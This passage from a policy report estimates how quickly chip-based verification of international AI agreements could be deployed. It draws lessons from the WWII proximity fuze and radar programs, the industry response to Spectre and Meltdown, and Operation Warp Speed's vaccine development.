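However, inspectors can't check only the largest sites. Huawei's data center in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but that is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times what the example training run needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a state could spread a secret training run over several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Six sites with 5,000 H100s each would have the 30,000 chips needed, though slow connections between them could make the run take longer.

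Inspecting old chips would work well alongside building the feature into new ones. Suppose inspectors covered sites with 44% of the old computing power by the time every new chip had the feature. If total computing power then grew 2.5 times a year, the share with neither inspections nor the feature would start at 56%, fall below half in six weeks and reach 10% in just under two years. After that, inspectors would mostly be looking for old chips at smaller sites, whose owners may not have declared them.

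## What do the proximity fuze and wartime radar show?

Two American electronics programs from World War II are among the most encouraging precedents for a crash program. The proximity fuze program put a radio inside an antiaircraft shell, and a ship's crew shot down an enemy plane with such a shell 29 months after work began. The radar program built sets around a newly invented British tube. The first sets were in action after 17 months, but one of the best took 40.

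### A radio inside a shell

In 1940, a gunner firing at an aircraft had to set the shell to explode after a certain number of seconds, and a small mistake about the range could make it burst too far away to do any harm. A proximity fuze sends out a radio signal, and the aircraft reflects part of it back. *The VT Fuze* (Rowland and Boyd, 1953), a chapter of the Navy's official ordnance history, describes how the outgoing and reflected signals combine into a ripple that grows as the shell gets closer. At about 70 feet, the ripple is strong enough to trip a switch and set off the shell.

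Radios then ran on vacuum tubes, glass devices that did the work transistors do now. The fuze's five tubes had to survive an acceleration 20,000 times that of gravity when fired from a gun, then spin almost 500 times a second. The whole fuze had to fit in a space about the size of a pint milk bottle.

The National Defense Research Committee, a new government body for military research, gave the job to Section T, a group led by the physicist Merle Tuve. One afternoon in 1940, Tuve asked a colleague, Richard Roberts, whether a glass tube could withstand the shock. Roberts tested one that evening at 8,000 times gravity. The next morning, his group attached another tube to a lead ball and dropped it from the top of a building, and the tube survived 20,000 times gravity, according to National Academies Press' *Richard Brooke Roberts*.

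The dates below come from Rowland and Boyd; Baxter's *Scientists Against Time* (1968), the official history of the wartime research office; and *APL and the VT Fuze* (1962), a history by the laboratory that took over the project.

| Date | Event | Months from start |
|---|---|---|
| August 1940 | Section T begins work | 0 |
| June 1941 | A manufacturer delivers the first complete batteries | 10 |
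| September 1941 | A complete fuze works at the end of its flight | 13 |
| November 1941 | The Navy hires the Crosley Corporation to prepare for production | 15 |
| January 1942 | 52% of fuzes from a pilot assembly line work in a firing test over water | 17 |
| August 1942 | The cruiser *Cleveland* destroys three target drones with four bursts | 24 |
| September 1942 | Factories are making 400 fuzes a day | 25 |
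| January 1943 | The cruiser *Helena* shoots down a Japanese bomber | 29 |
| End of 1944 | Factories are making more than 40,000 fuzes a day | 52 |

The *Cleveland* was a new ship, and about 90% of its gun crews were new recruits. Howeth (1963) recalls the test as an eyewitness in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*. The Navy had planned two days of firing but ran out of drones early on the first day.

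### Which faults the Navy would accept

The Navy had set a pass mark of 50% for the January 1942 test. Rowland and Boyd call this ridiculously low by normal standards, but a fuze that failed half the time would still be far better than the old kind. The low mark also made the tubes much easier to build. If only the tubes could fail, a five-tube fuze would work half the time with tubes that were each 87% reliable, since 0.87^5 ≈ 0.50. Factories later had to meet a standard of 98% for each tube, which would make the same fuze work about 90% of the time (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90).

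The Navy was much stricter about shells that burst too early, because they could kill the gun crew. Tuve's standard was no more than one burst near the gun per million rounds. Engineers tried a long series of safety switches to meet it, which delayed the more elaborate tests at sea.

A chip program would likewise have to decide which faults it can tolerate. A monitoring device that stops working is something like a dud, and a technician can replace it. A device that leaks its signing key is more like a shell that bursts in the gun, because the owner can then forge any record. Duds would matter more under a treaty than they did in the Pacific, because an owner could move forbidden work to the chips whose monitors had failed. Inspectors would need the right to have those chips switched off until the monitors worked again.

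The Navy also ordered production before testing was over. According to Baxter, research had cost a little over $1 million when the fuze passed a test in January 1942, and the Navy committed $80 million to manufacture soon afterwards. Rowland and Boyd say it had committed more than $50 million before anyone fired a fuze at a real target. Tuve likewise wanted his laboratory to save time, and didn't want "any damn fool in this laboratory to save money".

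A chip program could take the same gamble by booking wafers and packaging while hired attackers were still trying to break the samples. At worst it would lose the money it spent on them, provided nobody installed the chips before the attackers finished.

### From handmade tubes to assembly lines

Section T took 17 months to show that the fuze could work, but the factories needed almost three more years to reach 40,000 fuzes a day. The tubes caused the most trouble. Engineers had made the early ones by hand, and when Sylvania moved the work to assembly lines, quality fell well below the 98% standard. It recovered only after a campaign of training and inspection.

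Section T had hired five companies to design and make tubes, and all five designs survived being fired from a gun. In a September 1944 letter, which *APL and the VT Fuze* reprints in part, Tuve described what happened when the companies tried to mass-produce the tubes. The last column below assumes five tubes per fuze.

| Company | Highest output of tubes | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| First | Laboratory quantities, after two years of spending on pilot lines | Almost nothing |
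| Second | 4,000 a day | 800 fuzes a day |
| Third | 20,000 a day | 4,000 fuzes a day |
| Fourth | 260,000 a day | 52,000 fuzes a day |
| Fifth | 2 million in all, but too variable in quality | Production stopped in early 1943 |

The fourth company was evidently Sylvania, which became the only supplier. If the Navy had relied on the third company, it would have had working fuzes in 1942 but only a tenth of the output it needed by the end of 1944. All the prototypes worked, so they were little help in predicting this shortfall.

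This is good evidence for paying for several designs at once, but the benefit would be smaller for AI chips. The five tube companies had separate production lines, so one could succeed where another failed. Competing AI chips would mostly be made in the same TSMC factories and packaging lines, so extra designs would do little to relieve a shortage of manufacturing capacity.

Testing continued throughout production. In October 1942, the factories sent 500 fuzes a day to a depot in California for fitting into shells, and every day the Navy flew a tenth of them back to its proving ground at Dahlgren, Virginia. Kolakowski reports in *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History* that the range worked around the clock and that the program used 1.8 million fuzes for testing. That is about 8% of the 22 million that industry made by August 1945. The program cost about $1 billion, and the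 price of a fuze fell from $732 to $18.

The fuzes were useful well before production peaked. In 1943, a quarter of the 5-inch antiaircraft rounds that the Navy fired had the fuze, and that quarter accounted for 51% of the kills. A round with the fuze was therefore about three times as likely to bring down a plane as one without it.

### A British tube and a rooftop radar

Radar finds objects by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. With shorter waves, a smaller antenna can produce a narrow beam, so a precise radar set can fit in an aircraft. In the summer of 1940, American researchers wanted to build such sets using microwaves, with wavelengths of 10 centimeters or less, but they had no tube that could produce strong enough pulses. British physicists had invented one, the cavity magnetron, and a British mission brought it to the United States that September, according to MIT Lincoln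 Laboratory.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then set up the Radiation Laboratory to build radar around the magnetron. Research began on November 10, 1940. By January 4, 1941, a set on an MIT roof was picking up echoes from the Boston skyline. In March, another set, carried on a plane, detected other planes five miles away. The Army had already asked for fifteen sets for an experimental night fighter, which Baxter calls the laboratory's first "crash program".

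The laboratory moved fastest when it could adapt a radar set it already had. During a flight over water in late March 1941, its night-fighter radar proved very good at finding ships. German submarines were sinking large numbers of merchant ships, so engineers modified the set to find surfaced submarines. They later rushed to finish ten hand-built sets for a squadron of B-18 bombers. On the night of April 1, 1942, just under 17 months after the laboratory opened, one bomber's crew found a submarine from 11 miles away and bombed it.

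The SCR-584, a radar for aiming antiaircraft guns, took much longer. In October 1940, the committee in charge of microwave research decided to build it. People had to steer the antennas of older radars, but this one would follow an aircraft automatically. Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022) reports that an experimental version could do so by May 1941, as shown by a movie camera it pointed at the plane. In February 1942, the Army tested a version in a truck and found it accurate to 20 yards in distance and 0.06 degrees in direction.

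But soldiers didn't use the SCR-584 in combat until February 1944, at Anzio in Italy (FortWiki's *SCR-584*). The Army had revised its requirements in December 1942, and CESL's *Radio Set SCR-584* (1943), a secret progress report from that August, still lists plans to repackage the set. Of the 40 months from decision to combat, 24 came after the successful trial. Those 24 months probably included training and transport as well as manufacture, but they still show that much of the job can remain after a successful demonstration.

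Hand-built equipment also made up less than 1% of the value of the radar delivered to the armed services by July 1945. Baxter values the sets that the laboratory and its model shop built in their crash programs at $25 million, out of a total of $3 billion. Ordinary factories made the rest. By June 1943, they had delivered nearly 6,000 sets of the laboratory's design and were making more than 2,000 a month.

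The laboratory's staff grew from 450 to over 1,700 during 1942, reached 2,700 in 1943 and peaked at nearly 4,000. Many of them did work that the founders had not expected. The original plan was to build a rough working model and let a manufacturer do the rest, but this succeeded in only a few cases. So the laboratory sent staff to the factories, or brought the manufacturers' engineers to MIT, to develop the production version together.

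This is a problem for plans such as Ammann and Dalrymple's, which leave industry to turn an outside group's prototype into a product. The laboratory's experience suggests that engineers from Nvidia or another chip company should join such a group at the start, and that some of the group's members should later move to the company.

Both programs also worked closely with the people who would use their equipment. According to Allard, Section T had good relations with the Navy's ordnance officers and sent its own people into war zones. Three of its scientists became naval officers so they could travel with the first fuzes and teach crews to use them. The Radiation Laboratory opened a branch in Britain and sent staff close to the front. The users of verification devices would be inspectors and data-center technicians, who could try early versions on a small cluster within months.

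### How the enemy affected the schedule

The Allies had shells with proximity fuzes for almost two years before they let most of their soldiers use them. American and British commanders allowed crews to fire them only over water, because the enemy might find a failed fuze on land, copy it and use it against Allied bombers. They also kept the fuze out of the Mediterranean for about six months after introducing it in the Pacific, partly because the Germans seemed more likely than the Japanese to have equipment that could detect its radio signal.

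The Army had asked for a million fuzes in September 1942, and the Navy began producing them for ground forces in November 1943. Commanders made an exception in 1944 to defend London against German flying bombs, but they banned general use over land until December 16 of that year. Before lifting the ban, they had estimates of how quickly Germany or Japan could copy the fuze. The ban worked, since neither country ever produced an equivalent or found a way to jam the fuze. A verification program couldn't protect its device by withholding it, because it would have to give the device to the party it was meant to check.

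Radar was harder to hide because every set transmits signals that an enemy can detect. In February 1942, two German battleships escaped through the English Channel while Germany jammed British radar. The United States had just begun its own work on jamming, which soon moved to a new laboratory at Harvard. By August 1944, that laboratory had 810 employees, and jamming had become a large program with its own scientists and factories.

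German engineers had made jamming easier by crowding most of their radars into a narrow range of frequencies. Allied bombers dropped strips of foil that produced false echoes, and some carried a transmitter called Carpet that drowned out the real ones. The changes that helped German radars resist Carpet made them more vulnerable to foil, and vice versa, and the Allies kept using both. By late 1944, half or more of Germany's experts in high-frequency radio were working on the problem. A team that hurries to patch a security chip could likewise create a new weakness while fixing an old one, so the attackers should test the whole device again after each repair.

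Baxter reports that American designers at first gave little or no thought to how an enemy might jam their radar sets, because secrecy had kept nearly all information about jamming from them. In late 1942, officials began a program to fix this, and a committee later wrote the designers a handbook. A chip program can avoid the mistake cheaply by having people who attack hardware for a living review the specification before anyone designs a circuit. Some of these people work for intelligence agencies and may need permission to tell a chip company what they know.

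### How an AI chip program compares

The table compares the wartime programs with the earlier estimates for a new AI chip. It assumes that the chip gets priority at the factory and that nine to 16 months are enough to design it.

| Stage | Proximity fuze | SCR-584 | New AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to successful trial, or to first tested sample | 17 months | 16 months | 12–19 months |
| From there to first use | 11 months | 24 months | About 9 months, if a commercial yield takes a year from tape-out |
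| Correction of a faulty version | Probably days for a tube or circuit | Probably days for a circuit | 114 days for a full respin |
| Spread after first use | A quarter of the Navy's 5-inch antiaircraft rounds in 1943 | – | Half of AI computing power in 9–15 months |

An AI chip program could keep up with the wartime programs surprisingly well if nothing went wrong. Its last stage might even be faster, because total AI computing capacity is growing so quickly. But the 12-to-19-month figure makes the chip program look slightly better than it should, because it ends when a chip passes ordinary production tests. At the same point, the fuze and the radar had already passed trials of the job they were meant to do, while a security feature would not yet have been tested against attackers.

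The biggest difference is how long it takes to correct a mistake. In late 1944, Japanese torpedo planes near the Philippines began using radar at a frequency too low for the US fleet's jammers. The Navy asked General Electric for a new tube. The company's engineers settled on a design within 24 hours and delivered more than 50 tubes within a week of the request. Fuze designers also learned quickly from failures, because they could fire a shell straight up, recover it and see which part had broken.

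Chip designers would get far fewer attempts. Suppose they had the same 17 months, or about 530 days, that Section T took to pass its test. With priority at every stage, the first version of a chip takes 84 days from tape-out to a tested sample, and each full respin adds 114. Even if the design were finished on the first day, there would be time for only four versions:

84 + 3 × 114 = 426 days.

A fifth would take the total to 540 days. If the first design took nine months, only two versions would fit. A team that could try a new circuit every week would get about 75 attempts in the same 17 months.

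Simulation and FPGAs make up for much of this. Engineers can correct the logic of a license check many times a day before sending the design to a factory, which nobody could do with a vacuum tube. But a flaw that shows up only in the finished chip still requires a respin.

The wartime programs also started with a part that already worked. The magnetron solved radar's hardest problem before the Radiation Laboratory existed, and Roberts learned within a day that an ordinary tube might survive being fired from a gun. The signing keys and secure boot in current chips give a location check a similar head start. A program that needs a tamper-proof enclosure has no such part yet.

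The fuze is therefore a better precedent for an add-on device than for a new AI chip. Engineers can build a network tap or a tamper-evident enclosure largely from parts already on sale. If an attacker gets into the enclosure, the engineers might have a stronger one ready the following week, as long as the fix doesn't need a new chip.

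## What does the response to Spectre and Meltdown show?

Spectre and Meltdown are security flaws that researchers found in 2017 in processors made by Intel, AMD and others. The industry took seven months to prepare the first patches and 15 months to sell the first chips with fixes built into the silicon. This is good evidence of how fast chip companies can respond when the hardware is already in customers' machines, as most AI chips would be when a crash program began.

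To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but some of the data it fetched stays in its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can time how long the processor takes to read different addresses, work out which data it fetched, and reconstruct a secret such as a password or signing key.

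Horn (2018), of Google's Project Zero security team, described three variants. Variants 1 and 2 are together called Spectre. Variant 1 makes a program read past the end of a list, and variant 2 makes the processor wrongly predict where a program will jump next. Variant 3, Meltdown, lets an ordinary program read the operating system's memory. In one test of variant 1, Horn read about 2,000 bytes a second. At that speed, an attacker who knew where to look could copy a 32-byte signing key in under 0.02 seconds. GeekWire reported that the flaws had gone unnoticed for up to 20 years.

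### From private report to new silicon

Google normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In a letter to Congress, Intel (2018) said that Google extended the deadline to January 9, 2018, because the companies needed more time. A small group developed the fixes, and Intel then told computer makers and cloud companies so that they could test the fixes. SecurityWeek reported that the flaws were disclosed six days early, after outsiders noticed that operating-system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a serious processor flaw.

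| Date | Event | Months since report |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2017 | Google privately reports the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm | 0 |
| January 3, 2018 | The flaws become public; operating-system patches follow that month or are already out | 7 |
| January 8, 2018 | Intel issues new microcode | 7 |
| January 22, 2018 | Intel asks the industry to go back to the older microcode | Almost 8 |
| March 15, 2018 | Intel has released microcode for every affected product of the past five years | 9.5 |
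| Late August 2018 | Whiskey Lake laptop chips have the first repairs in silicon | 15 |
| April 2019 | Intel formally launches Cascade Lake, its first server chip with repairs in silicon | 22 |

Developers had a head start on the Meltdown patch. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018), researchers had already proposed separating the operating system's memory from that of ordinary programs to stop a different attack. Linux developers adopted the idea, and Microsoft and Apple produced similar patches.

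Fixing Spectre usually required a microcode update as well, according to Redmondmag's *Intel Meltdown Patch Reboot Problems* (2018). Microcode is the code inside a processor that controls how it carries out some of its instructions. The processor loses the update when it is switched off, so the startup firmware or the operating system must reload it each time the processor starts.

Intel's first microcode update made some computers restart unexpectedly. Nestor (2018) reported in *Intel Identifies Cause of Reboot Issue* that the company told manufacturers to withdraw the update and return to the previous year's version. This remedy would cause problems for a verification feature. Rollback protection stops owners from reinstalling old firmware, so the chip company would have to reissue the old code under a new version number. Until a corrected update arrived, a cheating owner would also have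 a good excuse for running without the feature. A crash program should try its update on a few clusters of each chip type before sending it to everyone.

By mid-March, Intel had released updates for all its affected products of the past five years, its chief executive announced in a statement printed in TechPowerUp's *Hardware-based Protection Coming to Data Center and PC Products Later this Year* (2018). Seven to ten months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a crash program would need to write and release an update that relies on hardware already in the chips. The estimate doesn't include installation, for which Intel depended on computer makers and their customers because it sells parts rather than finished computers. Some machines would have gone without the updates for much longer.

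### What the patches cost

Running instructions early makes processors faster, so restricting it slows them down. *Effect of Meltdown and Spectre Patches on the Performance of HPC Applications* (Simakov, Innus and colleagues, 2018) reports performance losses of 2–3% for scientific programs on one machine and 5–11% for programs spread over several. Some individual functions slowed by up to 74%. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2018), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, reports that the losses were hard to avoid even on dedicated systems where security is a lesser concern.

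The slowdown varied by manufacturer and by fix. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* cites benchmarks in which Linux with its default fixes ran 7–16% slower on Intel processors and 3–4% slower on AMD's. A method Google devised against variant 2 reduced performance by 5–10% on working servers. A much blunter method, which makes the processor wait at every branch in a program, reduced performance by 62–75% in a benchmark.

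A verification update might slow AI chips too. A 5% slowdown across all of them would be equivalent to losing 1.9 million of the 38 million H100s estimated earlier for December 2026. At $17,000 each, that is about $32 billion of computing power. Governments could compensate the owners for far less than the $650 billion it would cost to replace the chips. They might have to, because a slowdown gives even honest owners a reason to want the feature removed.

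### What the new silicon fixed

The first hardware changes covered only part of the problem. The table follows Intel's official list of affected processors.

| Variant | Whiskey Lake, first version | Cascade Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Spectre) | Software | Software |
| 2 (Spectre) | Microcode and software | Hardware and software |
| 3 (Meltdown) | Hardware | Hardware |

Intel's own list and Tom's Hardware's *Intel Unveils Cascade Lake, In-Silicon Spectre And Meltdown Mitigations* both show that Cascade Lake fixed only Meltdown entirely in silicon. Cutress (2018), in *Intel at Hot Chips 2018*, reported that the chip would need no software against Spectre variant 2, but Intel's list is the better authority. The later Sapphire Rapids server chips divide the fixes between hardware and software in the same way.

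The Meltdown repair seems to have worked. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* found no leak from the attack on a Whiskey Lake chip with the software patch switched off, although some related attacks still succeeded. Variant 1 took more work to repair, because programmers had to find the vulnerable places in their code. Linux had about 15 such repairs in April 2018 and around 120 roughly a year later.

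Intel could repair Cascade Lake because the chip was still in development. Lisa Spelman, who ran Intel's server processor business, said in *An Interview with Lisa Spelman, VP of Intel’s DCG* (Cutress 2018) that the company had held back the chip's tape-in until the new circuits were ready. (Tape-in is roughly the equivalent of tape-out for a company with its own factories.) The engineering took more than two weeks, but Spelman said it delayed the product by only "a couple of weeks", which Intel hoped to recover later in development.

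Some of Intel's next desktop chips used new silicon and included repairs for Meltdown and a related flaw, but others launched alongside them reused older silicon and lacked those repairs, according to AnandTech's *Intel’s New Core and Xeon W-3175X Processors*. Customers could buy either kind as a new product, so an agreement that required verification features in "all new chips" would have to specify new silicon. Otherwise, a company could keep selling an old design under a new name.

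Intel moved quickly, but its first laptop chips with hardware fixes came almost eight months after the first patches, and its first server chips with fixes came 15 months after. A crash program that starts with firmware would probably have to rely on it for at least that long.

### Later flaws of the same family

Researchers were still finding related flaws in August 2026, more than nine years after Google's first report. These are some of the better-known ones.

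| Flaw | Made public | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | August 2018 | Exposed data inside SGX, a protected area of Intel processors |
| RIDL, Fallout and ZombieLoad | May 2019 | Leaked data from buffers inside Intel processors |
| Branch History Injection | 2022 | Made variant 2 attacks possible again on Intel processors |
| Indirect Branch Predictor Delayed Updates | May 2025 | Weakened variant 2 protection in Intel processors from 2018 to 2024 |
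| TONTOU | August 2026 | Got past defenses on Intel and AMD processors |
| Zero-at-ret | August 2026 | Could expose data on some Intel processors |

Some of these flaws were in the emergency fixes. While studying Branch History Injection, Intel's security team found that one of AMD's 2018 fixes was inadequate, and AMD recommended another (Tom's Hardware, *Intel Finds Bug in AMD's Spectre Mitigation, AMD Issues Fix*). The 2025 flaw affected processors that Intel had sold with hardware protection against variant 2. *Spectre CPU vulnerability yet again discovered in 2018-2024 Intel CPUs* (Solca, 2025) quotes Intel as "strengthening" that protection.

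Manufacturers also sold new chips with flaws they had already heard about. Researchers showed Intel a leak related to ZombieLoad in March 2018, and it stayed secret until May 14, 2019. The first Whiskey Lake chips went on sale between those dates, and they need microcode and software protections against that group of flaws.

MIT researchers Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan used an attack called TONTOU to copy a file of password data from an AMD system running Linux in half of their attempts, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. They told AMD and Intel on February 5, 2026, and the Linux fix is dated June 2, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Those four months are clearly faster than the seven for Spectre and Meltdown, though this repair was smaller. AMD published its bulletin in August and attributed the problem to the way Linux implements one of its defenses.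 Intel wrote in *TONTOU* (2026) that it considered its existing guidance sufficient.

Intel's *Affected Processors* lists its newest server chips, such as Granite Rapids and Clearwater Forest, as unaffected by several of the latest flaws, including Zero-at-ret. In May 2025, Intel said it knew of no real-world attacks using flaws of this kind. That is reassuring for an ordinary customer but less so for a treaty, because a state that had found a way to forge its records would keep it secret.

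### When the owner is the attacker

Intel's customers wanted the repairs to work, but a data center owner subject to the inference-only rule might prefer an update to fail. The seven-to-ten-month estimate therefore applies only to owners who cooperate.

Intel's engineers also had a clearer goal than engineers adding a new function, such as a license check, would have. After the repair, programs had to give the same answers as before without leaking secrets, so existing tests could catch many mistakes, though they evidently missed the unexpected restarts. A new function has no such tests.

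The usual way of disclosing security flaws would also be a problem under a treaty. Researchers tell the manufacturer, which tells the customers who have to install the fix, and the public hears later. One of those customers may be the party most likely to exploit the flaw. Hiding the purpose of an update might not help for long, since in January 2018 outsiders guessed from the patches alone that something was wrong.

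Suppose a cluster's owner learned of a flaw on the day researchers reported it, and could use it to forge the cluster's records. The 30,000-chip cluster in the running example could have completed two 96-day training runs in the 216 days between Google's report and public disclosure, and one in the 117 days between the TONTOU report and the Linux fix.

A patch is also not enough if the flaw has already exposed a chip's signing key, because the owner could then falsely attest that the firmware is current. The manufacturer would have to give the chip a new key in a way the owner couldn't imitate. If the hardware didn't allow that, the chip would need replacing.

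Governments had very little to do with the response in 2017. A senator said at a hearing covered by MeriTalk that only IBM had reported telling the US government before the flaws became public. A treaty could not leave so much to the companies. The parties would need to agree beforehand who hears about a flaw first, and whether the affected clusters should be switched off or guarded until it is repaired.

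## What does rapid COVID-19 vaccine development show?

The first COVID-19 vaccines reached emergency use in the United States in 2020, 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Developing a vaccine typically takes about ten years or longer, according to HSToday. Skeptics of the 2020 effort pointed out that nobody had ever brought a vaccine against a new pathogen to approval in under four years, according to BioCentury.

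The American company Moderna developed one of the first two vaccines. Its vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike that the virus uses to enter cells. This lets the immune system learn to recognize the spike without exposure to the virus. The dates below come from *Testimony of Dr. Stephen Hoge*, a statement to Congress by Moderna's president (Hoge, 2021); a company announcement reprinted by Pharma's Almanac (2020); and a briefing document from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2020).

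| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since genome |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Chinese authorities share the virus's genome | 0 |
| January 13 | Moderna and government scientists settle the vaccine's genetic sequence | 2 |
| February 7 | Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials | 27 |
| March 16 | First volunteer in phase 1, a small safety trial | 65 |
| May 29 | First volunteers in phase 2, with 600 people | 139 |
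| Late July | Phase 3 begins, with about 30,400 people | About 200 |
| November 21 | Cutoff for the final count of infections | 315 |
| November 30 | Moderna asks for emergency authorization | 324 |
| December 18 | FDA grants it | 342 |

Moderna had its first batch of vaccine after 27 days. The other 315 days, or 92% of the total, went mostly into testing and review. A chip program would take much longer to reach its first sample. If design took nine months and making samples with priority took 84 days, the first tested sample would arrive on day 358. The vaccine was developed and authorized in 342 days, and by then a chip program would not yet have a finished chip for hired attackers to test.

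### Starting each step early

Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between the US health and defense departments, announced in May 2020. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the companies the partnership backed mostly followed the traditional steps but overlapped them. Every company that had reached phase 3 trials by January 2021 began them before finishing phase 1. At least half began testing on people before completing certain animal studies, relying partly on results from earlier vaccines of the same type.

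Vaccine companies also shortened the pauses between steps. One company said it would normally take six months to review its phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time it took three weeks. Another chose a dose that people tolerated and that seemed most likely to work, and left the search for the smallest effective dose until later.

A chip program could do the same with a monitoring device. The first version could have a bulkier enclosure or use more power than necessary, as long as it was hard to break into. Engineers could make it cheaper after the first devices were in use.

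All six companies still tested their vaccines for safety on a small group before giving them to thousands of people. The equivalent for an AI chip is to let attackers try to break an FPGA version while engineers finish the layout, and to wait for the attackers' first findings before tape-out.

### Paying before the results

Warp Speed originally planned to back eight vaccines, two using each of four technologies, according to its leaders (quoted in Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*), but it ended up with six using three technologies. The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. The table shows the first production contract for each vaccine, each for 100 million doses, as reported in GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021).

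| Company | First production contract | Status in late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | Authorized December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion | Authorized December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen | $1 billion | Authorized February 27, 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | Phase 3 results announced; no US request |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | Results from its British trial only |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion | Still in phase 2 |

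Novavax received US authorization in July 2022, while AstraZeneca and Sanofi never did. The first contracts with these three companies were worth $4.6 billion, but the government could cancel them and pay only for work already done and some related costs.

Backing several vaccines greatly improved the odds. If each one has a one-in-three chance of succeeding on time, a single vaccine fails two times in three. With six independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

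1 − (2/3)^6 ≈ 91%.

The six vaccine candidates weren't fully independent, because all of them taught the immune system to recognize the same spike protein. But they used different technologies, and the two newer ones produced the first three authorized vaccines. The older technology, already used in hepatitis B vaccines, came last. A chip program that backed only the most familiar approach could likewise end up with the slowest one.

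Under its contract, Pfizer received nothing until FDA had authorized its vaccine and the doses arrived. Moderna's contract paid it as it reached milestones, which helped its cash flow while the trials continued. Moderna would also earn an extra $3 a dose, on top of $12.25, if authorization came by January 31, 2021, a bonus worth $300 million on 100 million doses. Because the bonus required FDA authorization, it encouraged speed without rewarding carelessness. A speed bonus for a chip company should likewise depend on whether outside attackers judge its verification features secure.

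Because the companies started production early, the vaccines were ready to ship as soon as FDA authorized them, but in smaller quantities than promised. Warp Speed's chief adviser had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury judged about ten times too high. Moderna had delivered 17.8 million doses by the end of that year. The companies had released 63.7 million by the end of January 2021, and officials expected enough for every American adult by the end of May, more than 16 months after the virus's genome was published.

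Money could not remove every shortage. Some supplies that used to ship within a week took 4 to 12 weeks, even though officials gave priority ratings to supply contracts. Putting finished vaccine into vials was another bottleneck, so Moderna sought permission to put up to 15 doses in each vial instead of 10. Packaging could also delay AI chips. For an add-on device, one remedy would be to build one enclosure for each eight-chip server instead of one for each chip, so the factory would need to make only an eighth as many enclosures.

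### Waiting for infections

Phase 3 could end only when enough volunteers had caught COVID-19. Half the volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo, and neither they nor the staff assessing them knew who had received which. The researchers counted only cases that began at least 14 days after the second dose, and planned to run the final analysis after 151 such cases.

The first look at the data was due after 53 cases, but the total had already reached 95 by the cutoff on November 7. Two weeks later it was 196, with 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. Since the groups were almost equal in size, the vaccine's efficacy was about

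1 − 11/185 ≈ 94.1%,

which matches the figure that FDA reported from a more careful calculation.

A larger trial would have collected cases sooner. Infections were rising steeply that fall, which sped up the trial a great deal. It could have taken much longer if infections had been declining.

More volunteers could not have removed the other delay. The FDA wanted at least half of the participants to have been observed for two months after their second dose. Side effects from a vaccine usually begin within six weeks, and a shorter period would not have shown whether protection lasted more than briefly. The doses were four weeks apart, so the trial needed about three months even with unlimited money, and it took just under four.

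Some tests of a verification device also have a minimum length. Engineers have to keep an enclosure in a working data center for a few months to find out whether it raises false alarms during ordinary maintenance. More money would let them test more enclosures at once, but they would still have to wait for rare repairs and for seals to age.

### Decades of preparation

The 27 days to the first batch depended on much older work. By 1978, scientists had used small fatty capsules to carry mRNA into mouse and human cells (Bunk, *The beginnings of mRNA*). Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman later found a way to modify mRNA so that it didn't cause inflammation. *Persistence Pays Off* (Tabak, 2023) calls this the discovery that made the vaccines possible, and they won a Nobel Prize for it in 2023.

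A separate problem was that the spike protein changes shape when it attaches to a cell, and the immune system needs to learn to recognize the earlier shape. A case study from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) traces the solution to work on RSV, another respiratory virus. Researchers then found a small change that held the spike of the MERS coronavirus in its original shape, and NIH scientists adapted that change to the new virus in early 2020.

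Moderna had its own head start. It was founded in 2010, had worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2015 and had begun building a factory in 2016. In the two years before the pandemic, it made more than 100 batches of mRNA for human trials. By early 2021, it had raised over $5 billion from investors and partners.

The US government spent little on the early research compared with what it spent during the pandemic. In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) found $31.9 billion in relevant US government spending from 1985 to March 2022, of which only $337 million came before the pandemic, as reported in CIDRAP's *35 years of US investment in research led to development of mRNA*. Purchases of doses made up $29.2 billion of the total (CEPR's *Massive Public Investment Made COVID-19 Vaccines Possible* (2023)).

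Spread over 35 years, $337 million is about $10 million a year, the same as the upper end of what Longview planned to give to chip verification. Philanthropists could match the annual public spending on the research behind mRNA vaccines, but not the billions in private investment or the decades of work. Moderna could keep its capsule and factory process and change only the genetic sequence. The nearest equivalent to those reusable parts in chip security is a finished root of trust such as Caliptra.

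### The same bets on chips

A chip program could copy most of Warp Speed's financial methods at much lower cost than Warp Speed. The costs below are based on the earlier estimates for wafers, chip designs and engineers.

| Method | Version for chips | Loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Production during trials | Process 10,000 wafers while attackers test the first samples | $200–300 million |
| Several vaccines | Pay for three rival AI chip designs and use one | $800 million for the other two |
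| Several technologies | Pay six teams to build different add-on devices | Up to $140 million in labor if all six fail |
| Payment on delivery | Promise to buy devices that outside attackers fail to break | Nothing for the government |

Even if every bet in the table failed, including the third chip design, the loss would be about $1.6 billion, or 8% of what the government had committed to Warp Speed by March 2021.

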